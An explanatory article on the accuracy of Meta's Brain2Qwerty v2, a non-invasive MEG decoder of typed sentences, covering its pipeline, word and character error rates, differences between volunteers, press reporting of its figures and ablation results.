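# The accuracy of Brain2Qwerty v2 and how it varies between participants

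## What Brain2Qwerty does and how its errors are counted

Brain2Qwerty is an experimental system that reconstructs typed sentences from recordings of the typist's brain activity, using sensors outside the skull. Meta's artificial intelligence laboratory, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), developed it with partners in France and Spain. Meta announced the second version, Brain2Qwerty v2, on 29 June 2026. The long-term aim is to help people who have lost the ability to speak or move after a brain injury to communicate without surgery. Implants, which are electrodes that a surgeon places in or on the brain, have already given a few of these people a way to communicate. But the surgery carries risks of haemorrhage and infection, as Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, which introduced the first version of Brain2Qwerty (v1).

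Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) report an average word error rate of 39 percent for v2 in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. Meta's public announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), reports 78 percent word accuracy for the best volunteer. To interpret these figures, readers need to know what the volunteers were doing and what counts as a wrong word.

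### The typing task

In the v2 experiment, healthy volunteers heard a sentence, paused briefly, and typed it on a keyboard without seeing the text on a screen, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. In the v1 experiment, volunteers read the sentence instead of hearing it. According to *DECOMEG*, the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language's public release of the v1 recordings, the words appeared one at a time, then a cross stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds, and when it vanished the volunteer typed the sentence from memory.

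The pause helps separate the brain's response to the sentence from the activity of typing it. Not displaying the typed text helps in a similar way, since letters appearing on a screen would trigger visual responses. It also prevents typists from seeing their mistakes.

Brain2Qwerty uses recordings from the typing phase, in which the sensors largely pick up the brain's control of the fingers. According to The Decoder, the measurable activity in the v2 recordings comes mainly from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. When v1 got a letter wrong, it tended to output a key close to the right one on the keyboard, which also suggests that it relied on signals for finger movement. The system therefore does not read silent thoughts. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out a drawback: the system learns from typing,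 which its intended users cannot do.

### What MEG records, and why the machine is so large

Active neurons carry small electric currents. When many thousands of neighbouring neurons are active together, their currents produce a faint voltage on the scalp and a faint magnetic field outside the head. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltage with electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the field with sensors around the head. In the v1 experiment, each took 1,000 readings a second, fast enough to follow individual key presses.

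The skull distorts the electrical signals that EEG measures more than the magnetic signals that MEG measures. Bone conducts electricity poorly, so it weakens and blurs the voltages, and activity from separate patches of cortex arrives at an electrode mixed together. Magnetic fields pass through bone and skin almost unchanged. This matters for typing because the patches of motor cortex that control different fingers lie close together and overlap. Lévy and colleagues cite MEG's higher signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the wanted signal relative to everything else in the recording) as a reason for using it, and their simplest test supports this. A basic linear classifier told left-hand from right-hand key presses with 74 percent accuracy from MEG and 64 percent from EEG. Some of that advantage may come from the equipment, since the MEG scanner had 306 channels and the EEG cap had 64. For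 v2, the researchers recorded only MEG.

The cleaner signal requires a bulky scanner in a shielded room. The brain's magnetic field measures about 100 femtotesla outside the head, while the Earth's is about 50 microtesla, roughly 500 million times stronger. (TechRadar's *Meta can turn your thoughts into words typed on a screen* puts the ratio at a trillion, which is too high.) Lifts, passing cars and mains wiring add fluctuating fields. The room's walls shield the scanner from these outside fields. Conventional MEG sensors are also superconducting and work only at a few degrees above absolute zero, so they sit in a tank of liquid helium with a helmet-shaped hollow at the bottom for the head. The sensors can't move with the head, and TechRadar notes that even a slight tilt scrambles the signal. For the v1 recordings, the researchers also needed a keyboard with silver springs under the keys,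 because magnetic parts moving near the scanner would have shown up in the data.

### From brain signal to sentence

The v2 pipeline has three parts. An encoder produces characters, an aligner groups them into words, and a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text, writes the sentence. *Text Without Typing*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the parts work together.

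The encoder first uses a convolutional neural network to pick out short recurring patterns in the signal. The output goes to a Conformer, which combines convolution with the transformer design used in LLMs, so it can relate distant moments in the recording. The encoder outputs a sequence of characters, including spaces.

The encoder's training method allows it to work without being given the times of the key presses. In *Myovox*, a paper on reading speech from the muscles of the face, Madishetty (2026) identifies this method as connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Under CTC, the network gives a probability at each small step in time for every character and for a "blank" symbol that stands for no new character. The most probable symbols might be b, b, blank, l, u, u, blank, e. A fixed rule merges repeats and then removes blanks, which leaves "blue". A real double letter, as in "see",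 survives only if a blank falls between the two e's. Many different runs of symbols reduce to the same text, and training raises the combined probability of all the runs that reduce to the correct sentence. The researchers therefore need to know the sentence but not when each letter occurred.

For each character, the encoder also has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the corresponding stretch of signal. The aligner passes these embeddings through a plain neural network, groups them into words at the spaces the encoder predicted, and averages each group into one word embedding. If the encoder has spelled a word correctly, training moves the aligner's embedding closer to the LLM's embedding for that word and further from those for other words.

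An embedding can preserve information that is lost when the model picks a single character. If the signal fits "v" almost as well as "b", the text shows only "b", but the embedding can keep some trace of "v", which may help the LLM pick the right word.

The LLM is Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters. It receives the characters and the word embeddings and generates a sentence. An ordinary LLM is not trained to interpret vectors derived from brain recordings, so the researchers fine-tuned this one with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. They trained one adapter for each of the nine volunteers, then averaged the adapters.

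Because the LLM writes a new sentence instead of correcting individual letters, it can recover a good sentence from a garbled string, but it can also produce a fluent sentence that has almost nothing to do with what the person typed. In an example The Decoder gives from the volunteer with the worst results, the target was "cars are not allowed on this road" and the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs".

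In v1, the researchers had to supply the exact time of every key press. For each key press, the system used a convolutional network and a transformer to assign a character to a half-second window of signal. An n-gram model, a statistical model of which characters tend to follow which, then corrected the resulting string, with no LLM involved.

Meta says the v2 pipeline can decode in real time, while The Decoder reports that it can't yet, although working without keystroke timing removes one obstacle. The Decoder's account fits the design better, because an LLM that works from the characters of a whole sentence presumably has to wait until the typist has finished it.

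### Word and character error rates

The standard way to score a decoder's output comes from speech recognition. One takes the sentence the decoder should have produced, the target, and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn the output into it. The changes fall into substitutions (S), where one word stands in place of another, deletions (D), where a word of the target is missing, and insertions (I), where the output has an extra word. With N for the number of words in the target, the word error rate (WER) is

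WER = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula with characters in place of words. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, a paper on a paralysed man who spelled out sentences through an implant, defines both rates this way, so the measure is used for both implants and non-invasive systems.

Take the target "please bring the blue cup here" and suppose the decoder produces "please bring a blue cup".

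| Target | please | bring | the | blue | cup | here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | please | bring | a | blue | cup | (missing) |
| Error | | | substitution | | | deletion |

One of the target's six words is substituted and one is deleted, so the WER is 2/6, or 33 percent. The target has 30 characters, including spaces. Changing "the" to "a" takes one substitution and two deletions, and losing "here" adds five deletions (four letters and the space before them). That makes 8 errors in 30 characters, a CER of 27 percent.

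Using the smallest possible number of changes matters when the output skips a word. If the output for "please bring the blue cup here" were "bring the blue cup here", a position-by-position comparison would count all six words as wrong, because every word after the missing "please" would be one place too early. The WER counts only one deletion in six words, or 17 percent.

Meta's announcement uses word accuracy, which is 100 percent minus the WER. The output in the table has a word accuracy of 67 percent, and v2's average WER of 39 percent corresponds to a word accuracy of 61 percent. Word accuracy is only roughly the share of words the system got right, because the WER also counts insertions. *Text Without Typing* describes the WER as the percentage of words guessed wrong, which is approximate for the same reason. If the target is "come here" and the output is "can you come over here now",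 the output contains both target words in order, plus four extra words. Four insertions over a target of two words give a WER of 200 percent and a word accuracy of minus 100 percent. The WER has no upper limit because N counts only the words of the target, while the output can be any length.

### How a few wrong letters become many wrong words

A word counts as correct only if every letter in it is correct, so the WER is a much harsher measure than the CER for a decoder that works letter by letter. Lévy and colleagues print a Spanish example from v1, before its language model had made any corrections. The target was "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks) and the output was "el geneficon cupera los riesgoo". The five character errors in 31 characters give a CER of 16 percent, but they fall in three of the five words, so the WER is 60 percent. A missing space raises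 the WER even more, because decoding "blue cup" as "bluecup" is one character error but two word errors, a substitution and a deletion.

The share of words that contain an error depends on how the letter errors are spread. The v2 encoder on its own gets 28 percent of characters wrong. If those errors fell independently of one another, a five-letter word would be correct with probability 0.72 to the fifth power, about 19 percent, and a three-letter word would be wrong 63 percent of the time. But the encoder gets only 55 percent of words wrong, so its errors must cluster, with many in some words, sentences or volunteers and almost none in others.

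The two rates can also move in opposite directions. If one system decodes "blue" as "bkue" and another decodes it as "same", both get one word wrong, but the first gets one character wrong and the second gets three. An LLM nearly always outputs real words, so its mistakes tend to involve more wrong characters. v2's final sentences have a slightly higher CER than its encoder's raw output, despite a much lower WER. A percentage described only as "accuracy" is therefore ambiguous. The figure of up to 80 percent that accompanied v1 counted characters, while the 61 and 78 percent for v2 count words.

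### Errors of meaning

Neither rate accounts for meaning. In the cup example, "a" for "the" counts as one word error, as "red" for "blue" would, though only the second mistake would identify the wrong cup. The sentence about falling down the stairs shares only the word "not" with its target, in the same position. That match lowers its WER to 6/7, or 86 percent, even though the word conveys nothing of the original.

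The v2 researchers therefore also report a semantic error rate, which The Decoder describes as a measure of how far the output's meaning is from the target's. By that standard, "please bring a blue cup" should do well and the sentence about the stairs very badly. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of such systems by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), says that exact transcription and the reconstruction of meaning require different tests, even when both produce text.

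A semantic score is harder to interpret than a WER, however. Anyone with the two sentences can recompute a WER by hand, but distance in meaning has no agreed unit. Researchers often use a language model to turn each sentence into a vector and then measure the distance between the vectors, so the score depends on the model. Semantic error rates are therefore useful for ranking systems that the same researchers scored in the same way, but much less useful for comparing results across papers.

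## The June 2026 experiment and its headline figures

The 39 percent average word error rate comes from about 90 hours of MEG recordings. Nine volunteers each spent ten hours in the scanner and together typed about 22,000 sentences. *Text Without Typing* reports that they typed in English, whereas the v1 volunteers typed in Spanish.

### Nine volunteers and 22,000 sentences

The group typed 22,000 sentences in total, or roughly 2,400 per person. The timing confirms that this is not a per-person figure. Ninety hours divided by 22,000 is about 15 seconds per sentence, a reasonable time to hear a sentence, pause and type it. A volunteer who typed 22,000 sentences in ten hours would have had 1.6 seconds for each.

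Zhang and colleagues call the material "natural sentences", and The Decoder reports that it was far more varied than the v1 material. The one target sentence in The Decoder's account, "cars are not allowed on this road", is an everyday statement of seven words. Variety makes the test harder because a decoder has to work out the letters when there are thousands of different sentences, whereas it can learn to recognise a few repeated sentences as wholes. Variety also helped in training, according to the researchers, who said v2 could manage without keystroke timing only because it had ten times more recordings per person and more varied sentences to learn from.

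The 39 percent figure comes from healthy volunteers who physically pressed the keys, so it doesn't measure how well the system would work for someone who can only try to move. For much the same reason, *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding language from MEG, treats the Brain2Qwerty results as separate from work on speech interfaces.

### New sentences from familiar people

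An error rate is informative only if researchers test the decoder on recordings they kept out of training. They usually divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing the model's settings, and a test set for measuring the final error rate. Madishetty, for example, divided 9,660 recorded sentences into 8,500 for training, 760 for validation and 400 for testing, tuned every setting on the validation sentences, and then ran the tuned model once on the test sentences.

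Pooled training, in which one model learns from all the volunteers, makes it harder to keep the training and test data separate. Suppose two volunteers typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and the researchers put one recording in the training set and the other in the test set. The LLM could have learned the sentence during fine-tuning and might then produce it from a few correct letters, even though the test recording was new. To prevent this, researchers have to put every recording of a given sentence in the same set.

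Neither Meta's announcement nor the paper's abstract describes how the sentences were divided between training and testing. The results make it unlikely, though, that the LLM had memorised the test sentences. The encoder gets 72 percent of characters right on average, which means about nine mistakes in a string of 33 characters. Such a string still resembles the correct sentence far more closely than any of 22,000 others, so an LLM that had memorised the test sentences could usually pick out the right one. v2 gets 39 percent of words wrong, much more than one would expect if it were looking up known sentences. A smaller overlap between training and test sentences could still have lowered the error rate somewhat.

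Most words in an everyday English sentence will also appear somewhere among thousands of other sentences, and a decoder may recover a word that was frequent in its training data, such as "road", more easily than a rare one. v2 can in principle produce words that were absent from its training sentences, since its encoder works letter by letter. Madishetty accordingly lists it among systems with this ability, called open-vocabulary systems. For v1, Lévy and colleagues separately tested words that were absent from the training set. A similar breakdown for v2 would show how much of its accuracy depends on familiar vocabulary.

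The researchers also used AI agents to change the pipeline's code and run experiments aimed at lowering the error rate. Meta's engineers then chose the final training configuration by hand. Such a search tends to favour settings that happen to suit the sentences used for scoring, so the agents needed a validation set separate from the test sentences. Otherwise, the final error rate would look better than it should. Meta also does not say in its announcement whether the agents had a separate set. In their survey, Yang and colleagues treat missing details of a study as unknown, not as evidence for or against a system, which seems the right approach here.

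The researchers tested v2 on the same nine people whose recordings had trained it. The 39 percent figure therefore applies to people who have already spent hours in the scanner supplying examples, not to someone using it for the first time.

### The average and the best volunteer

The two main results appear in the press as four numbers, because some accounts count errors and others count accuracy.

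| | Word error rate | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine volunteers | 39% | 61% |
| Best volunteer | 22% | 78% |

Madishetty describes the 39 percent error rate as an average over the nine subjects. If each person counts equally, and the best volunteer's error rate was 22 percent, the other eight averaged about 41 percent ((9 × 39 − 22) / 8). The best volunteer therefore had roughly half the error rate of the rest of the group, but lowered the group's average by only about two points.

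An average error rate can also depend on whether researchers average the error rates of individual sentences or divide total errors by total words. For example, if a four-word sentence has two errors and a twelve-word sentence has none, their error rates are 50 and 0 percent, which average 25 percent. Dividing the two errors by all 16 words gives 12.5 percent. The results differ because the first method counts short sentences as much as long ones. The gap is seldom this wide across hundreds of sentences, but it can reach a percentage point or two, so small differences between papers are not very reliable unless both used the same method.

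*Text Without Typing* gives a median word error rate of 47.8 percent across the nine volunteers under pooled training, which is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 39 percent. With that median, five of the nine had error rates of 47.8 percent or higher, so the other four would have to average 28 percent or lower. A gap that large is possible, but it seems more likely that the 47.8 comes from a different configuration of the system, perhaps one without the final language model.

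When a volunteer makes a typing mistake, v2's score depends on whether its output is compared with the sentence the volunteer heard or the keys they pressed. InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) reports that v2 can correct its users' misspellings, which InfoQ calls an unexpected result. If someone hears "road" and types "raod", an output of "road" is correct by the first comparison and an error by the second. *Text Without Typing* describes the LLM as learning to generate "the correct sentence", which suggests that the researchers used the sentence the volunteer heard. That choice is sensible for communication, since people want the word they meant, but it means the score reflects ordinary spelling correction as well as decoding of the brain signal.

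### How many sentences came out right

For the best volunteer, v2 had a word accuracy of 78 percent but reproduced only 28 percent of sentences perfectly, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that 47 percent of sentences had at most one wrong word. By subtraction, 19 percent had exactly one wrong word and 53 percent had two or more.

Accounts differ on how many of the best volunteer's sentences were decoded with at most one word error. The figure is 47 percent in The Decoder, "half" in the paper's abstract and "more than half" in Meta's announcement. The Decoder's figure is the best one to use because it is the most exact and comes with a matching figure for perfect sentences. "Half" is then a fair rounding, but "more than half" overstates the result.

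The difference matters more for how the result is worded than for the science. Each volunteer typed about 2,400 sentences. If the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing, the best volunteer's result would be based on about 240 sentences, and chance alone could move a figure of 47 percent by six points either way.

The sentence figures also show how the errors are spread across sentences, which the word error rate does not. If each word independently had a 78 percent chance of being right, a sentence of n words would be perfect with probability 0.78ⁿ and would have exactly one wrong word with probability n × 0.22 × 0.78ⁿ⁻¹. (This treats each error as a wrong word and ignores extra words in the output.) For a seven-word sentence, the formulas give an 18 percent chance of a perfect result and a 52 percent chance of at most one error. The table compares these probabilities with the real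 results for several sentence lengths.

| | Perfect | Exactly one wrong word | At most one wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words, independent errors | 29% | 41% | 70% |
| 6 words, independent errors | 23% | 38% | 61% |
| 7 words, independent errors | 18% | 35% | 52% |
| 8 words, independent errors | 14% | 31% | 45% |
| 10 words, independent errors | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| Best volunteer, as reported | 28% | 19% | 47% |

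None of the calculated rows fits the best volunteer's results. The share of perfect sentences matches the row for five words, while the share with at most one error falls between the rows for seven and eight. The mismatch is clearest in the middle column. If errors were independent, sentences with one error would be more common than perfect ones at all of these lengths, but the volunteer had many more perfect sentences than sentences with one error.

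A mixture of short and long sentences could produce some of this pattern, so it is worth checking whether length alone could explain it. Dividing the second formula by the first gives the expected number of one-error sentences for every perfect one:

n × 0.22 / 0.78, or about 0.28 × n

The real ratio is 19 to 28, or 0.68, which requires n to be 2.4. When sentence lengths vary, n is the average length of the perfect sentences, so if errors were independent, v2's perfect sentences would have to average about 2.4 words.

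The sentences as a whole must have been much longer, given the error rate. With 19 percent of sentences containing one error and 53 percent containing at least two, the best volunteer's output had at least 1.25 errors per sentence. At 22 errors per hundred words, that requires an average length of at least 5.7 words. For independent errors to explain the results, the test material would need many two-word sentences alongside much longer ones, which would be unusual in natural English. The conclusion also holds under Meta's more generous wording. If 52 percent of sentences had at most one error, independent errors would still require the perfect sentences to average only three words.

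The errors must therefore cluster in certain sentences. v2 tends to get a sentence entirely right or to get several words wrong. If the average length was seven words, the 53 percent of sentences with two or more errors had about two and a half errors each. The encoder's errors also cluster, but its published averages cover all nine volunteers, so part of that clustering could reflect differences in accuracy between participants. Such differences can't explain the clustering in the best volunteer's sentences.

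Two causes seem likely. The quality of the recording can change from one sentence to the next, such as when the volunteer's head moves. And the LLM chooses words that fit together, so a wrong word early in a sentence can lead it to choose later words that fit the wrong meaning.

At a given word error rate, this clustering leaves more sentences that need no correction, which helps someone trying to communicate. But the sentences with errors tend to have more of them, and a listener may find it harder to guess what the person meant when three words are wrong than when one is.

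The abstract and Meta's announcement give sentence-level results only for the best volunteer. The same formulas give a rough estimate of those results at 61 percent word accuracy. If errors were independent, only 3 percent of seven-word sentences would be perfect and 17 percent would have at most one wrong word. If errors clustered, the share of perfect sentences would probably be higher, perhaps much higher, but an average volunteer must still have had far fewer of them than the best one.

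### "Up to 78 percent"

Meta's announcement gives the 61 percent average before the best participant's 78 percent. Both figures appeared in press coverage, but not always with equal prominence. The Next Web followed Meta's order, with 61 percent "rising to 78 per cent for the best participant". The Decoder put both error rates, 39 and 22 percent, directly under its headline. i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences* opened with "up to 78% word accuracy for the best participant" and did not mention the average in its introduction.

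The i-SCOOP wording, "up to 78 percent", is accurate but summarises the group poorly because it gives only the highest of nine results. The highest result tends to rise as a study recruits more people, even if the system stays the same. One volunteer reached 78 percent and the other eight averaged about 59 percent, but a reader may take "up to" to mean that anyone can reach 78 percent under good conditions. The average across all nine, 61 percent, is a better single figure for v2.

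InfoQ used the average accuracy in its headline, but its article confuses the two versions of Brain2Qwerty. It says that v2 works from EEG or MEG, that the volunteers read the sentences, and that the character error rates were 29 and 65 percent. Those details all belong to v1. Other headlines misdescribed what the system decodes, which is what someone is typing. Open Magazine ran *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery*, and Road to VR went further with *Meta's Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy*. An accuracy of 78 percent would be far more surprising for reading thoughts than for reconstructing typing.

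### Whether the decoding was live

Meta and The Decoder disagree on whether v2 can decode in real time, but distinguishing what the researchers did from what the design might allow makes their accounts easier to reconcile.

The published error rates come from decoding the recordings after the sessions. The researchers needed all nine volunteers' data before they could train the pooled model, and they then compared several versions of the system on the same recordings. In a live test, they would finish training first, bring a volunteer back to the scanner, and have the system produce each sentence during the session. Neither the abstract nor Meta's announcement reports such a test.

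The abstract uses "real-time" only to describe the MEG recordings. MEG tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond, while functional MRI tracks blood flow, which lags seconds behind. Live decoding requires fast recording, but fast recording does not show that the rest of the system can keep up.

The design gives Meta a reasonable basis for the wording "capable of real-time sentence decoding". v2 no longer needs key-press times, which a person who cannot press keys could not supply. It probably still has to wait for the sentence to end. v1 had to wait too, which is why Lévy and colleagues said it did not operate in real time. The volunteers took about 15 seconds over each sentence, including the listening and the pause, so a system that needed a second or two after the last key press could still keep pace with them. If "real-time" means producing each sentence shortly after the person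 finishes it, v2 may well be capable of it. Showing words while the person is still typing would require a different design.

That change would probably reduce accuracy. Madishetty's work on facial muscles compared an encoder that uses only past signals, as a word-by-word system must, with a Conformer that could use the whole sentence. The word error rate was 41 percent with the first encoder and 26 percent with the Conformer. The encoders also differed in other ways, so access to later signals may not explain the whole improvement, but Madishetty attributes most of it to the wider context. v2's encoder is also a Conformer, and a version without access to later signals would lose some of the information that helps it distinguish letters.

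In the experiment, each sentence had a known place in a fixed routine of listening, pausing and typing. A user at home would start and stop at will, and a live system would have to detect both. The v2 volunteers typed without seeing any text, whereas users of a live system would see the output and could repeat a failed sentence or learn which habits give a cleaner signal. Yang and colleagues note that communication in live use depends on calibration, feedback and user control as well as on decoding accuracy. The 39 percent error rate therefore does not account for the help that feedback might give or the difficulties of continuous use.

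## Tests of the model's parts on the same recordings

The 39 percent word error rate is the result of v2's encoder, aligner and LLM working together. Zhang and colleagues say that AI made this accuracy possible in three ways: deep learning replaced hand-crafted methods of detecting events in the signal, a fine-tuned LLM drew on the meaning of the sentence, and AI agents refined the code. Researchers can measure what one part contributes by removing or replacing it and decoding the same recordings again. Because the volunteers, sentences and scanner are the same, any change in the error rate must come from the decoder.

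### Three decoders compared

The researchers compared the full system with the encoder alone, which had nothing to correct its characters, and with the encoder followed by an n-gram model, as in v1. The Decoder reports the average error rates of all three. The last column of the table gives character errors per word error, assuming the proportions of "cars are not allowed on this road", which has 33 characters and seven words.

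| Decoder | Word error rate | Character error rate | Character errors per word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% | 2.4 |
| Encoder and n-gram model | 43% | 26% | 2.9 |
| Full v2 (encoder, aligner and LLM) | 39% | 31% | 3.7 |

The 43 percent error rate comes from v1's correction method applied to v2's encoder, although *Text Without Typing* gives it as v1's error rate. The original v1 had a different encoder, needed keystroke timing and decoded Spanish.

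The full system gets 16 percentage points fewer words wrong than the encoder alone. Adding an n-gram model, a much older and simpler technique than an LLM, to the encoder gives 12 of those points. Replacing the n-gram model with the aligner and a four-billion-parameter LLM gives the other four. The Decoder reports that the full system also had the lowest semantic error rate of the three setups, but doesn't give the figures.

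A four-point gap is probably too large to be explained by which sentences the researchers happened to test. Madishetty measured a similar gain, 4.7 points, from adding an LLM to the decoder for facial muscles, and checked it with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test sentences with replacement and recalculates the gap between the two decoders each time. With 400 test sentences, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3.3 to 6.2 points. If the v2 researchers tested on a tenth of their 22,000 sentences, and the errors varied about as much, their interval would be less than half as wide.

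Nine volunteers is a small sample. If the LLM and the n-gram model were equally good, the LLM would still do better for all nine volunteers by chance in 1 of 512 such experiments, and for at least seven of them in 9 percent. The strength of the evidence that the LLM would also help new users therefore depends on how many of the nine it helped, which readers can't tell from an average.

### Why v2 gets more words right and more letters wrong

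The LLM can lower the word error rate while raising the character error rate because a wrong word counts as one word error no matter how many of its characters are wrong.

Suppose the target word is "road" and the encoder outputs "rosd", which is one word error and one character error. If the LLM changes it to "road", both errors disappear. If the LLM changes it to "stairs", there is still one word error, but the character errors rise from one to five. That increase cancels out the characters saved by four successful corrections of this kind.

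The last column of the table fits this explanation. In a sentence of 33 characters, the encoder makes about nine character errors, spread over nearly four words, while Brain2Qwerty v2 makes about ten in fewer than three words. The LLM corrects many of the words that were nearly right and adds character errors to some of the others.

The n-gram model improves both rates by using which letters tend to follow the last few. It can turn "rosd" into "road", but it can't replace a whole phrase with a more plausible one. According to The Decoder, the n-gram model rarely produces a real word. That can't be true in general, since a word error rate of 43 percent means that at least 57 percent of the target words were exactly right. It may be true of sentences with a very weak signal, where the n-gram model outputs a string of letters and the LLM writes a sentence.

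Bayes' rule describes how any decoder should combine a signal with knowledge of the language. For a recording x and a possible sentence s,

P(s | x) ∝ P(x | s) × P(s)

The first factor on the right is how well the sentence explains the recording, and the second is how likely the sentence was before anyone looked at the recording. Suppose the signal favours "glue cup" over "blue cup" by three to two, but people write "blue cup" a thousand times as often. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 667 to one for "blue cup". The decoder will nearly always be right to choose it, but it will be wrong whenever someone means "glue cup".

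An LLM doesn't separately calculate how well a sentence fits the signal and how likely it is in English, but training pushes it towards similar behaviour. When the signal is strong, it rules out nearly every sentence except the right one. When the signal is so weak that thousands of sentences fit about equally well, the LLM outputs a likely English sentence with little connection to the recording. Unusual content, including names and odd requests, is most likely to be replaced by something ordinary.

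### Invented sentences

In an extreme case, "cars are not allowed on this road" became "had she not fallen down the stairs". The word error rate for that sentence is 86 percent, but the character error rate is 55 percent (18 errors in 33 characters). The two sentences share some fragments, such as the "all" in "allowed" and "fallen" and the "th" in "this" and "the". The encoder may have decoded these fragments correctly, and the LLM may then have built a sentence around them. But any two English sentences share some letters, so the overlap could also be a coincidence.

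"Had she not fallen down the stairs" would probably mislead a listener more than garbled letters would, because nothing in the sentence shows that it is wrong. A string such as "csrs arw npt aklowef" is obviously unreliable, and a reader who can't work it out will ask the person to try again. But a nurse who read the sentence about the fall on a patient's screen might go looking for an injured woman, and the patient would need some other way to say that it was wrong. Many people who have lost their speech can still signal yes or no, for instance with their eyes, and a practical system would have to use that signal to confirm its sentences. It could also show the encoder's raw characters next to the LLM's sentence, or hold back a sentence when the encoder's probabilities are low.

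Another way to limit invention is to restrict what the LLM may write. Madishetty tested two versions of an LLM that received a list of candidate sentences from the muscle decoder. One had to choose from the list, so it could neither make up a sentence nor recover a correct one that was missing. The other could write its own correction. Madishetty checked whether this second version ever produced a correct sentence that was absent from the list, which would suggest that it had remembered the sentence from training, and found no cases.

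That check works well for memorised answers, but it would miss a sentence like the one about the stairs because it counts only correct sentences. To measure invention in v2, researchers would have to count the fluent sentences that have little to do with their targets. The best volunteer's sentence-level results don't show how common invention is either, since the 53 percent of sentences with two or more errors could include both small slips and complete inventions.

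The v2 researchers prefer the word and meaning scores to the character score because communication depends on meaning. This is reasonable for a finished sentence. Someone who asks for a blue cup cares whether the listener understands "blue", and if the word is wrong, it hardly matters whether one letter or three are different.

The word error rate probably exaggerates how much the LLM helps a human reader, because readers can correct some misspellings themselves. It counts "plesse brinf the bkue cup" as three wrong words out of five, although most people could read it easily. The semantic score may have a similar bias if the researchers calculated it with a language model, because such models represent ordinary sentences better than misspelled ones. A fairer comparison would show people each decoder's output and ask them what the typist meant. The n-gram model, which made the fewest character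 errors, might do better on that test than its word error rate suggests.

### How the aligner and the LLM learn

The way the researchers trained the aligner and the LLM affects how much of the brain signal reaches the final sentence. The aligner learned to match its word embeddings to the LLM's embeddings for the right words and not to those for other words. A common formula for this kind of training is the InfoNCE loss, which Madishetty used to match muscle signals to recorded speech. With z for the embedding derived from the signal, e⁺ for the embedding of the right word, and a sum over all the words in the comparison, it is

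loss = −log [ exp(sim(z, e⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, e)/τ) ]

"Sim" measures how similar two embeddings are, and the setting τ controls how heavily the loss penalises wrong words whose embeddings are close to z. The loss approaches zero when z is much closer to the right word's embedding than to any other.

The aligner learns only from words the encoder spells correctly, probably because the other cases are ambiguous. If the encoder misses the space in "blue cup", the aligner averages seven letters into one embedding, which has no single correct word to match. But the embeddings are most useful to the LLM where the encoder has made a mistake, and there the aligner depends on the signal for a misspelled "blue" resembling the signal for a correctly decoded one.

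To fine-tune the LLM, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it contains about 6.6 million numbers. With a rank of 16, which Madishetty used for the muscle decoder, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain only about 82,000 numbers. Training nine such adapters, one for each volunteer, therefore takes far fewer computing resources than training nine LLMs.

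Averaging the nine adapters produces a single LLM for everyone. If the researchers averaged the products, the result is

W′ = W + (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B₉A₉) / 9

Averaging the nine adapters preserves the changes they all share, such as those that help the LLM interpret word embeddings, but shrinks a change found in only one adapter to a ninth of its size. The averaged LLM therefore keeps the general skill of turning noisy input into a sentence but loses most of what each adapter learned about one person's typical errors. This may be better overall, because each adapter learned from only about 2,400 sentences and some of its individual changes were probably fitted to noise.

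### How much of the sentence comes from the brain signal

Every sentence that the LLM writes combines evidence from the recording with expectations about English. In the most informative test of this balance, which Madishetty describes from the v2 paper, the researchers gave the LLM the encoder's characters but no word embeddings. The LLM's word error rate was about six points lower than the encoder's, which puts it at roughly 49 percent.

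The full system reaches 39 percent, so adding the word embeddings improves the result by about ten points. Both versions had an LLM with the same general knowledge of English. If they were trained equally well, the improvement must come from information in the recordings that was lost when the encoder's output was reduced to one character at a time. This is good evidence that the LLM uses the brain signal and doesn't only correct text.

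The LLM with characters alone did worse than the n-gram model, at 49 percent against 43, which is surprising because an LLM captures far more about English. The n-gram model probably had better input. Decoders of this type usually search through the encoder's probabilities for every character, so they can select "v" where the encoder rated "b" slightly more probable. An LLM that receives only the chosen characters lacks these alternatives. The six points therefore probably understate how much knowledge of English helps a decoder that still has the encoder's probabilities for other characters.

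The encoder's 55 percent probably also reflects learned expectations about English as well as the brain signal, even before the n-gram model or the LLM is applied. A Conformer can relate distant parts of a recording, and this one was trained on thousands of English sentences, so it could have learned that "u" tends to follow "q" or that "th" often begins a word.

A more direct test would feed the finished system signals with no information about the sentence. Any remaining accuracy would have to come from expectations about language or from clues such as the length of the recording. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on v1. Because v1 receives a window of signal around each key press and processes the windows together, its network could in principle infer the typing rhythm. Typists hit some pairs of letters faster than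 others, so the rhythm alone might reveal some of the text.

The experiment replaced the MEG signals with synthetic signals that kept the arrangement of the windows. Balanced character accuracy, which gives rare and common characters equal weight, fell from 34.9 percent to 6.8 percent on the test data. Random guessing would give 3.45 percent, or one in 29. Timing could therefore account for only about a tenth of v1's accuracy above chance, and the rest depended on the brain recordings.

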